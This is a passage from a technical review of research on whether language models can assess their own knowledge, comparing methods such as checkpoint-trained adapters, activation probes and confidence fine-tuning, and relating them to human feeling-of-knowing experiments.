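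Here $a(q)$ depends only on the question, $s_t$ depends only on the checkpoint, $b$ is positive, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Easy questions would get a high score throughout, and harder ones would get a low score early and a high score later. These scores would fit the five labels in the example without using any information about whether the model had learned that particular fact.

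Measuring AUROC at each checkpoint wouldn't reveal such a rule, or even scores that never change. Suppose a model only gains knowledge, and each question gets a fixed score equal to the fraction of checkpoints that answer it correctly. Questions learned earlier then score higher than those learned later, and questions never learned score zero. At any checkpoint, every question the model gets right has a higher score than every question it gets wrong, so the AUROC is always 1 even though the scores don't track changes in what the model knows.

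In a separate small study, Fu and colleagues attached one trained adapter to successive checkpoints and found an AUROC above 0.80 at all of them, for both taught and held-out questions. At the 0.5 cutoff, however, omissions were more common at checkpoints near the original model, and illusions on held-out questions increased at later ones. This is probably because self-assessments rose as training went on, even on questions the training hadn't taught, as they would if the adapter used signs of how far training had progressed.

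A modified design could prevent the amount of training from revealing the label. The researcher would randomly divide the new facts into two halves and train two series of checkpoints from the same starting model, one on each half. At the same stage of training, the model would then usually answer a question correctly in one series and incorrectly in the other. Some checkpoints should also lose facts. The final test would use facts that the adapter had never seen labelled.

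*Strangers to Themselves* addresses a similar problem in training models to describe their own behaviour. It fine-tunes four models on measurements of their own behaviour. The paper argues that only the part of a model's behaviour specific to that model can test self-knowledge, because the raw rates of behaviour are strongly correlated across models.

### Results after one update

On the 1,000 held-out TriviaQA questions, the gain from the adapter was much larger than the earlier loss. All the methods below start from the same updated Qwen2.5-7B. EliCal is an existing method that trains a model to express confidence.

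| Self-assessment after the gentler training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no", without further training | 67.9% | 0.603 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 67.9% | 0.571 |
| EliCal, with a small amount of training | 67.9% | 0.618 |
| Adapter trained across checkpoints | 69.9% | 0.770 |

Accuracy differs in the last row because the adapter also affects the model's answers. Four runs with different random seeds averaged an AUROC of 0.777, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the improvement is reliable. The illusion rate fell from 60% to 48%, and the omission rate from 28% to 19%.

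The model's accuracy on these questions had barely changed during the update, so the increase on them doesn't measure tracking. It does show that the adapter ranks questions well. The adapter had 5,000 questions from the same dataset to learn from, and it may rank well partly by recognising which kinds of question this model tends to miss, as Seo and colleagues' small encoder did for LLaMA. On the taught questions, AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.803, but that increase doesn't measure tracking either, because the adapter had trained on the labels of those same questions.

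Methods other than the adapter can also reach a good AUROC. The original model reached 0.810 with a fully trained version of EliCal, before any update. Fu and colleagues matched this with a third stage of training, which raised AUROC from 0.770 to 0.809. In this stage, the model writes brief reasoning, says whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains what it lacks. A correct answer after a justified "yes" earns 2 points, a valid explanation earns 0.5, and a wrong answer after an unjustified "yes" loses 2. Because the reasoning comes first, the resulting confidence score is no longer strictly P(IK).

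### Three updates in a row

A self-assessment that follows the model should keep working after further updates. Fu and colleagues divided the 5,000 questions into three parts and taught one part per round. They trained an adapter after the first round, then either left it frozen or retrained it on the checkpoints of each new round.

| Round | Held-out accuracy | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, retrained | Illusions, frozen | Illusions, retrained |
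|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.9% | 0.798 | 0.798 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 0.776 | 0.800 | 68.8% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 0.754 | 0.797 | 75.2% | 19.5% |

The frozen adapter's AUROC fell by 0.044 in two rounds, about three times the sampling error of a single AUROC here. It still ranked the questions fairly well, but the illusion rate rose from 46% to 75% while accuracy hardly changed. The frozen adapter evidently predicted "yes" more often as the model received more training. Retraining the adapter corrected this, but required grading thousands of new answers after every update. This shows that self-assessment can be refitted to a changed model, which is easier than following the change without retraining.

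The frozen adapter could have provided a much better test of tracking, but Fu and colleagues report only its results on held-out questions. It had never trained on the questions taught in rounds 2 and 3, where accuracy rose from 67.6% to 93.8% and from 63.1% to 93.8%, a net gain of roughly 950 correct answers. If its scores rose more on those questions than on the held-out ones, neither memorised labels nor a general drift towards "yes" could explain the difference. Familiarity with the taught subjects still could, so the test would also need a placebo.

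### Training judgement alone, or after knowledge

Training a single version of the model is simpler than training across checkpoints. Fu and colleagues tried this on seven models, either without teaching them any facts or after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning alone had reduced AUROC in six of the seven.

| Model | AUROC, original | AUROC, judgement only | AUROC, knowledge then judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
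| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.519 | 0.732 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.529 | 0.784 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.724 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.672 | 0.717 | 0.735 |

Both kinds of training improved AUROC in every model. When judgement training came second, the models kept most of the accuracy they had gained from learning facts. Judgement training alone changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, except in the smallest model, where accuracy fell from 20% to 6%.

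The two models that had started near 0.5 improved the most. They may have had an internal signal that their self-assessments had never reflected, but they could equally have learned from the labels which kinds of question they usually get wrong.

Judgement training also doesn't guarantee usable predictions at a fixed cutoff. In the runs with stricter grading, the 7B, 14B and 32B models reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.83 after both kinds of training, but almost all their scores were above 0.5, so they predicted success on 82% to 91% of the questions they got wrong. In one LLaMA-3.1-8B run, AUROC reached 0.836 but accuracy fell to 8.6%. Halving the learning rate restored accuracy to 73.5% but lowered AUROC to 0.749.

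These results raise doubts about whether training across checkpoints is necessary. The 7B model reached 0.824 with judgement training on its final version only, compared with 0.770 for the adapter trained across checkpoints. The figures aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different training and test procedures, and Fu and colleagues don't report a matched comparison. Training across checkpoints should help most on questions that the model answers correctly at some checkpoints but not others, but they don't report separate results for those questions.

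### The LLaMA-2 result

Two older Meta models, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, learned new answers, but their self-assessment stayed near chance. Their AUROCs were 0.520 and 0.525 before training, and both were 0.500 after training on knowledge, judgement or both. Fu and colleagues suggest that correctness labels were not enough to bring out a usable signal in these models.

With 1,000 questions, even random scores would usually give an AUROC one or two hundredths away from 0.5. Six results of 0.500 therefore suggest another possibility, that the models gave nearly every question the same score, as they might if training had taught them always to answer "yes". In that case, this particular training would have failed, and the results would be weak evidence about what the activations contain.

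Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, had more success with the chat versions of the same two models. They measured confidence by the probability of the least probable token in each answer. They used the 10% of training questions with the lowest confidence as examples of not knowing, and the 20% with the highest as examples of knowing. They trained only the attention weights, hoping to leave the stored facts unchanged, and penalised the model for inconsistent replies when asked whether it knew the answer, what the answer was, and whether it was sure.

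Their score averages how often the model still correctly answers questions it originally got right and how often it declines or correctly answers those it originally got wrong. A model that never declines and never changes its answers scores 50%. On TriviaQA, the trained models scored 75.0% and 73.3%. Models trained with a simpler version, in which correctness determined the labels, scored 79.4% and 82.0%. Training on correctness labels can therefore teach LLaMA-2 chat models to separate many of the questions they can answer from those they can't. The test mostly measured declining to answer, so the results don't directly contradict the failed yes-or-no predictions, but they make it unlikely that LLaMA-2 models are generally unable to assess their own correctness.

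### "I don't know" labels that go out of date

Researchers usually teach a model to say "I don't know" by first asking it every question in a training set. If the model answers correctly, they keep the right answer as the training target. If it answers wrongly, they change the target to "I don't know". After training on this mixture, the model often refuses questions it could have answered. In one earlier experiment, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45% to 29%.

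Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, attribute part of this to stale labels. Training changes what the model knows, so it may become able to answer a question while the training data still tells it to say "I don't know". They call this dynamic conflict. (They also describe a static conflict, in which very similar questions have opposite labels from the start.)

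To see how often answers improve, they briefly trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well. The probability it gave to the right option rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had been below 0.5. On TriviaQA, they measured the share of right answers among ten samples. This share rose on only 12% to 23% of the questions the model had done poorly on, depending on the amount of training. These figures include increases of any size, so they overstate how many questions the model had learned to answer.

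Their method, CRaFT, discards weak questions that improved in this trial run and chooses "I don't know" examples from the rest. It also selects examples by how certain the model's answers are. Comparing the full method with a version that keeps the improving questions isolates the effect of discarding them:

| Model and test | Right answers, kept | Right answers, discarded | Wrong answers, kept | Wrong answers, discarded |
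|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, MMLU | 39.7% | 43.9% | 31.0% | 36.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, TriviaQA | 45.2% | 38.5% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, MMLU | 57.5% | 53.3% | 15.3% | 9.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, TriviaQA | 49.1% | 43.5% | 18.0% | 10.9% |

If stale labels were the main cause of excessive refusal, discarding them should let the model give more right answers. That happened in only one of the four cases. In the others, the model refused more often and gave fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues' combined score, which gives credit for avoiding errors, improved in those three cases. The method keeps the number of "I don't know" examples fixed, so it replaces discarded questions with others that the model was getting worse at. This may teach the model to refuse more readily.

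A later method, *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), selects training examples by their gradients, the directions in which they would push the model's weights. It chooses "I don't know" examples that are typical of unknown questions, and gives more weight to those that least encourage refusal on known ones. The two effects are hard to separate because, across training examples, the push towards refusing unknown questions had a correlation of 0.886 with the push towards refusing known ones. The researchers conclude that their method can reduce excessive refusal but not eliminate it. Its labels still come from the starting model, and they acknowledge that it treats training as static.

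*Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes another approach, in which a second model writes questions about each factual claim in a training response. The claim counts as known only if the starting model can recall it consistently. Training that preserves known claims should introduce fewer new facts than ordinary fine-tuning, so the labels may go out of date more slowly, but the model could still forget some of those claims during training.

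Test labels can go out of date in the same way. Suppose a researcher sorts test questions by whether the original model could answer them. If the trained model refuses a question that the original model missed, the refusal counts as a success even if the trained model has learned the answer. The score that Chen and colleagues used has this problem. To find out whether such a refusal is justified, the researcher has to prompt the trained model for an answer without offering "I don't know" as an option, and grade the result.

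## Self-assessment on unfamiliar domains

The adapter that Fu and colleagues trained across checkpoints may rank trivia questions well partly because it learned which kinds of trivia the model tends to miss. Testing it on subjects absent from its training is one way to find out. A predictor that relies on a record of the topics a model is good at should do badly on new topics, as Seo and colleagues' small encoder did when they separated its training and test domains. One that instead detects some sign of knowledge in the model's activations should still work, provided the sign looks the same in the new domain.

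Testing a predictor on an unfamiliar domain is a weaker test than changing the model, because only the questions change. Obscure names and large numbers make questions hard in many domains, so a predictor that gives such questions low scores could stay accurate without depending on the model's weights. Even perfect predictions in every domain could come from a fixed function of the question's text. A failure is also ambiguous, because the features that indicate knowledge may differ in the new domain, or errors there may be hard for any method to predict. To tell these two explanations apart, a researcher needs a second predictor trained on the new domain.

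### P(IK) on new tasks

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model on trivia alone to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. They then tested these predictions on arithmetic, LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage), writing Python functions and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They trained a second version on all of these tasks except GSM8K.

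| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia ranked questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly, and did so better than chance on all four new tasks. Larger models generally transferred better than smaller ones. Calibration transferred much less well, and the confidence scores on new tasks were mostly too low. On arithmetic the ranking was excellent, but the Brier score was more than four times that of the version with broader training. On LAMBADA the model gave low confidence scores to nearly everything, and its Brier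 score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Its Brier score on GSM8K looks respectable only because it got most of those problems wrong, and broader training made it overconfident there instead of underconfident.

The arithmetic result may have little to do with self-knowledge. Sums with larger numbers are harder for almost any model, so a predictor that gives those sums lower scores will rank sums well.

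Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) is partly specific to the model by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. On the 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model's average was higher than the other's on the questions it alone answered correctly, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points. Even in the domain P(IK) was trained on, most of its value on these questions was common to both models.

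### Question text against activations

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested the argument about domains directly, with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained two predictors on each model's TriviaQA results. One used only the question's text, which an OpenAI encoder had turned into 3,072 numbers. The other used the model's activations at the last token of the question, before it had begun to answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right ($\mu_1$) and for those it got wrong ($\mu_0$), and scored a new question with activations $h$ by its position along the line between the two averages:

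$$s(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{T}w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_1-\mu_0, \qquad \mu = \tfrac12(\mu_1+\mu_0).$$

They then tested both predictors on other datasets without retraining. The table gives the mean AUROC over the six models, along with the result of asking each model for a percentage.

| Test questions | Question text | Activations | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
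| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the predictor that used the question's text did better than the one that used the model's activations for five of the six models, but the activation predictor did better for all six on cities, birth years and arithmetic. This would make sense if the text predictor had learned which kinds of trivia each model misses and the activation predictor had found something more general. On medals, the activation predictor's advantage was small, and the text predictor did better for Qwen2.5-7B. Neither predictor was much use on GSM8K, probably because getting those answers right depends on reasoning that the model hasn't yet done when the researchers record its activations.

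The activations may still give better predictions partly because they describe the question better. When Mistral 7B answered questions about birth years, the correct answers with the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A language model's activations probably reflect how famous a person is more accurately than a general-purpose encoder does, and any well-read outsider could also use fame to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Predicting one model's results from another model's activations would help show how much of the advantage comes from the better description, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues don't report this test. They found that predictors trained on the narrower datasets often failed to transfer, so the breadth of the trivia questions seems to matter.

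### Training ten models to predict their accuracy

A predictor that carries over to new domains must be using some signal that exists there too. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to identify that signal. They used ten open models, nine with 3 to 9 billion parameters and Microsoft's somewhat larger phi-4. Their five multiple-choice datasets were MedMCQA (medicine), plus four-option and ten-option versions of both MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and a set of generated sums.

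They measured accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option, which is also how often it would be right if it sampled its answers. They then added a low-rank adapter and a probe at the end of the network, and trained both to predict this probability from the question and its options. They held out about a tenth of each dataset for testing and split the questions by topic, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology, for example, was tested on ophthalmology.

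Before training, Yax and colleagues asked each model for a percentage, and its replies had an average correlation of 0.04 with its accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.73, and predictions improved in every model on every dataset. Because both the training and the way of obtaining the score changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the models' own statements would have improved.

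### Accuracy and output consistency

Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency. It measures how strongly a model's answers concentrate on one option, whether or not that option is right. If the model gives the $M$ options probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, its output consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \ln p_i.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is largest when all the options are equally likely. $C$ is therefore 0 for a model that spreads its probability evenly and 1 for a model that always picks the same option.

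Suppose someone asks a model which city the Space Needle is in, before and after an edit that makes the model place it in Paris. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Seattle | Paris | London | Chicago | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| After the edit | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
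| A pure guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

After the edit, the entropy is $-(0.94\ln 0.94 + 3 \times 0.02\ln 0.02) \approx 0.293$, so $C = 1 - 0.293/1.386 \approx 0.79$. $C$ is the same before the edit, because the formula ignores which option has probability 0.94. A prediction based on output consistency would therefore be about right before the edit and badly wrong after it.

Such a prediction can still be the best one available. Suppose a predictor can see the model's option probabilities but has no idea which option is right, and suppose those probabilities are calibrated, so that option $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. The accuracy it should then expect is

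$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \times p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^2.$$

This also measures concentration. It is 0.88 in the first two rows of the table and 0.25 in the third, which is the minimum possible with four options. So a predictor trained to minimise its error on accuracy could easily end up following something close to output consistency.

On the medical test topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own correctness correlated more strongly with the consistency of its outputs (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). The predictions were close to its actual accuracy on questions it reliably got right, but much too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. They never fell below 25%, although its actual accuracy was often lower.

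On four-option arithmetic the order was reversed, and the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84). Here the copy of the model that made the predictions could evidently distinguish many confident mistakes from confident right answers.

### Distance from the training questions

Yax and colleagues take the correlation between a model's predictions and its accuracy, then subtract the correlation between those predictions and the consistency of its outputs. A positive difference means that the predictions follow accuracy more closely than consistency. The difference averaged −0.12 on the academic and medical test topics and +0.27 on arithmetic.

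The researchers suspected that the reason was how much the test questions differed from the training questions. The arithmetic test questions all multiplied a number by a single digit, while the training questions included single-digit addition and multiplication by larger numbers, so the test questions closely resembled some training questions. The philosophy and ophthalmology test questions had no such close matches in training. To increase the difference further, the researchers tested every trained model on all five datasets.

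| Training questions | Test questions | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Models trained on academic or medical questions followed output consistency even on arithmetic, so arithmetic questions alone do not make a predictor follow accuracy. The differences show only which quantity fits the predictions better. This means predictions that follow output consistency can still correlate highly with accuracy, as in the medical example.

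Yax and colleagues also measured how far each test question was from the training questions. They turned all 38,581 test questions into vectors with a separate encoder and calculated each one's average distance from its 100 nearest training questions. The farther away a question was, the closer the prediction came to output consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

This result is less independent of the arithmetic result than it seems, since 24,000 of the test questions are sums. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network and retrained everything, the predictions no longer followed accuracy much better than they followed consistency on arithmetic, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. The analysis also averages accuracy, consistency and predictions over all ten models, so it can't show whether a prediction follows something one model knows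 and another doesn't.

Moving the probe to the middle of the network also tested whether it was simply reading off how concentrated the option probabilities are. A probe at the last layer might do this, because the model computes those probabilities from that layer's output. Predictions from the middle of the network were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.55, but on the academic and medical topics they still followed output consistency by about the same margin as before. The signal therefore doesn't depend on placing the probe next to the output.

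On the academic and medical datasets, predictions followed output consistency early in training, on both training and test topics. With more training, they came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but never on the test topics. The models had learned which individual questions they answered correctly, but not how to spot confident errors on the test topics. On arithmetic, predictions began to follow accuracy almost as soon as training started.

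### First-person and third-person signals

Yax and colleagues describe a model's predictions of its own correctness as first-person metacognition when they follow the consistency of its outputs, because the model is using a property of its own internal state, which exists for any question. They compare predictions that follow accuracy to a third-person view. An outside observer who had seen the model's results could also learn how well it does on particular topics, but would have little evidence about a new topic.

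The consistency signal appears early and transfers to every dataset, which fits this reading. The reading also fits the proposal by Binder and colleagues that models simulate their own answers, since a simulation indicates how concentrated a model's answers are but not whether they are correct.

But neither label has been properly tested. If output consistency is a first-person signal, a model should predict its own consistency on distant topics better than another model could after the same training. Yax and colleagues had ten suitable models but report no such comparison. The comparison matters because the same questions are often hard for different models, so another model might be able to predict which questions a model will answer consistently.

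The third-person label fits the arithmetic result poorly. All the arithmetic test questions belong to one category, so an observer who knew only the model's success rate in each category would give them all the same score. A correlation of 0.99 requires much finer information. Some of it could come from visible features, such as the size of the larger number. Training on 108,000 arithmetic problems could also have taught the copy to recognise the right product among the options, which would let it detect the original's confident mistakes. It would then be relying more on its own knowledge of the answers than on the original's record. Yax and colleagues don't test for this.

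The term "first-person" needs a further qualification because the predictor is a modified copy of the model it predicts. The copy has an adapter and can no longer answer questions, while the labels describe the original model. The two share most of their weights, so the copy may compute something close to the original's answer when making its prediction. But teaching the original who Grete Stern's husband was would not change the existing copy.

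Attaching the same adapter to the updated weights would test whether its predictions follow changes in what the model knows. If the adapter has learned to use output consistency, its prediction of correctness should rise after an edit that teaches the model a true answer, but should not fall after one that teaches it a false answer. In a related result, Fu and colleagues found that the self-assessment they trained rose with consistency among questions the model always got wrong.

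### From TriviaQA to other factual questions

Fu and colleagues tested their systems on SelfAware, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, three datasets not used in training. The full method in this table combines the gentler teaching of facts, the adapter trained across checkpoints and the final stage that rewards justified answers. EliCal is the existing confidence-training method from their earlier comparisons.

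| AUROC | SelfAware | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 0.768 | 0.665 | 0.597 |
| Original model with EliCal | 0.702 | 0.735 | 0.636 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.519 |
| After gentler training, with EliCal | 0.590 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| Full method | 0.810 | 0.733 | 0.644 |

The full method beat the original model on all three datasets, by 0.042, 0.068 and 0.047. On held-out TriviaQA questions its advantage was 0.121, so roughly a third to a half of the improvement carried over. On Natural Questions and WebQuestions, EliCal did about as well on the original model, without any update to follow. After the gentler training its AUROC was much lower, although accuracy on all three datasets had changed by less than 3 percentage points. (EliCal may have had less training in that condition, as it did in the comparison on TriviaQA.)

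SelfAware is an awkward test because Fu and colleagues count any reply to its unanswerable questions as wrong, so a model can raise its AUROC just by recognising those questions. The full method also made the model predict success more often. The original model predicted success on 39% of the SelfAware questions it got right and 10% of those it got wrong. With the full method, these figures were 77% and 30%.

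AUROC can be lower on a new dataset because errors there are harder to predict, even if self-assessment transfers well. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues ran the whole procedure on Natural Questions, with 5,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing. AUROC rose only from 0.629 to 0.647. The test questions differ from those in the table, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but errors on Natural Questions seem hard to predict even with training on the same dataset.

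All three datasets also consist largely of short factual questions, similar to those in TriviaQA. The update had little effect on which of these questions the model could answer, so the results test how widely a predictor works but not whether it follows new knowledge.

### Confidence training on more distant subjects

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, covered a wider range of subjects. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to state their confidence on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia, then tested them on common misconceptions, medicine and law. The models gave the number along with an answer, so this isn't P(IK). On new questions from the training domains, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 and its calibration error fell by 0.57. The gains on new domains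 were much smaller:

| New domain | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

The difference in AUROC gains exaggerates the loss from changing domain, because the model started close to 0.5 on two of the three training domains. After training, its average AUROC was 0.76 on the training domains and 0.70 on new ones.

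The way Steyvers and colleagues made their training targets may explain why calibration transferred less well than ranking. They sampled ten answers to each question and found the share that agreed with the most common one. They then replaced that share with the actual success rate of questions with similar agreement. If questions with 80% agreement were right 55% of the time, the target would be 0.55. When they skipped this conversion, AUROC hardly changed but calibration error was 0.27 higher. Ranking therefore needed only the agreement among the model's answers, but calibration also depended on a conversion fitted to the training domains. That conversion could easily be wrong elsewhere, especially on misconceptions, where a model may give the same false answer every time. Calibration got worse in only one new domain, TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

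They also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. The model chooses before answering, so this task is closer to P(IK). In pairs where the model got exactly one question right, it chose that question about 5 percentage points more often after training, on both familiar and new domains. The result varied by domain, and on law the rate fell from 70% to 66%.

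Training on one of these tasks didn't reliably improve the other. This counts against the idea that a model has a single internal confidence signal that training only has to connect to the output. Training on both tasks together improved stated confidence on new domains, raising GPT-4.1-mini's average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74. Experiments that change a model's knowledge should probably test self-assessment on both tasks, since a model that fails one may not fail the other.

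Papers on more recent methods report that calibration transfers better. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. On TriviaQA and GPQA (graduate-level science), it had lower calibration error and Brier scores than rival methods, though some of those occasionally ranked answers slightly better. The researchers treat its result on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, separately because the change of domain was more extreme. The models' stated confidence still differed from their actual success rates on the new datasets.

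*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate calibrator on several stages of a model's development, much as Fu and colleagues did with their adapter. The calibrator was trained on mathematical reasoning but also worked on factual questions, where its advantage over rival methods was larger. It remained useful when attached to models that had gone through two other kinds of training, but worked less well where the training had probably changed the model's internal representations more.

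## Cues that depend on the model without being knowledge

Suppose a model learns whom Grete Stern married, and its self-assessment rises on that question but not on matched ones. The question's text can't explain the rise, but besides storing an answer, the training made the name more familiar to the model, gave one answer a much higher probability and made repeated answers agree more often. The self-assessment could have followed any of these changes.

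Familiarity, fluency (how easily an answer comes) and consistency are model-dependent cues, meaning that they vary with the state of the model but are not themselves knowledge. They are hard to separate from knowledge because they usually accompany it. Psychologists faced the same problem with people, and some of their experiments can be adapted almost directly for language models.

### Judging from whatever comes to mind

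People who can't recall a name can often tell whether they would recognise it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. In the 1960s, Joseph Hart attributed it to an internal monitor that detects whether the answer is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares such a monitor to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them. He argues that people have no such monitor and instead try to retrieve the answer, then judge by how much comes to mind and how easily. Because they can't directly check whether what comes to mind is right, wrong information should strengthen the feeling too.

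To test this, he showed 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. The students named colours for most of the next 18 seconds, then reported as many letters as they could remember. They lost all their points for a string if they reported a single wrong letter, which discouraged guessing. They then estimated their chance of picking the string out of a list of eight, and tried to do so.

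Koriat compared trials in which students reported the same number of right letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the average estimate of recognition was higher when students reported more wrong letters. Actual recognition was lower with more wrong letters in 15 of 19 comparisons. In two trials, students reported four wrong letters and gave estimates averaging 90 out of 100. In both, the student had recalled the string from the previous trial, and so had a clear memory of the wrong string. A convincing false edit to a language model may similarly lead it to give high estimates for wrong answers.

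The students' estimates were nevertheless good predictors of recognition, because 88.8% of the letters they reported were right. In an invented example, someone hears 100 questions, thinks of an answer to 60 of them, and predicts success whenever any answer comes to mind. If 90% of those answers are right, the predictions have an AUROC of 0.93. If only half are right, the AUROC falls to 0.79, although the person follows the same rule.

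The cue can also mislead. In an earlier study, Koriat asked people to match pairs of opposites in English with pairs in unrelated languages. Their ratings rose with accuracy on items that people mostly got right, but fell with accuracy on items they mostly got wrong. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* reports a similar result for general-knowledge questions: the feeling of knowing was stronger when a question readily brought answers to mind, whether or not people could recognise the right one.

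### Familiar parts without the answer

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) made parts of a problem familiar without teaching its answer. People practised two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, and each time had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and computing it. Reder and Ritter separately varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts. Exposure to the parts predicted the choices better than knowledge of the answer did, although the choices had at first seemed to follow that knowledge. Some problems switched the operator, so someone who had practised 23 × 27 might see 23 + 27, and people were just as likely to think they knew the answers to these as to the originals.

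Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested another possible explanation. A person might mistake 23 + 27 for the practised problem, 23 × 27, and begin to recall 621. The choice would then depend on starting to recall an answer, even though it was the wrong one. To test this, the researchers showed certain problems often but rarely let anyone answer them. On five of every seven presentations, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen whether to recall or calculate. Someone who saw such a problem 28 times therefore answered it only 8 times. If choices depend on having an answer available, people should treat the problem like one they have answered 8 times, and if choices depend on familiarity with the problem, like one they have seen 28 times. They found that familiarity explained the choices, even when people had last seen the problems a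 day earlier.

These decisions were very fast, and slower ones may use other cues. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) proposes that familiarity acts first, and that what comes to mind matters later, only if the question seems familiar enough. The evidence that familiarity alone produces the feeling of knowing is also mixed. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe found that exposure to the cue word of a pair raised people's feeling of knowing without improving recall, while generating the target word improved recall without raising the feeling. But in another of their experiments, with general-information questions, exposure to either the question or the answer raised the feeling.

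If self-assessment in language models has a similar two-stage structure, a newly learned answer should raise the score more when the subject is already familiar. The effect of knowledge would then vary with familiarity, so subtracting the effect of a placebo change would not isolate a fixed effect. A researcher could check this by teaching the model equally obscure facts about famous and little-known people.

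### Taking the memory away

Researchers can't ask an animal how likely it is to be correct, so they let it decline the test. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a 2001 experiment in which Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, had them pick it out from others. On some trials, they could decline the test and receive a less preferred food. The paper reports that the monkeys matched pictures less accurately after longer delays and declined tests at those delays.

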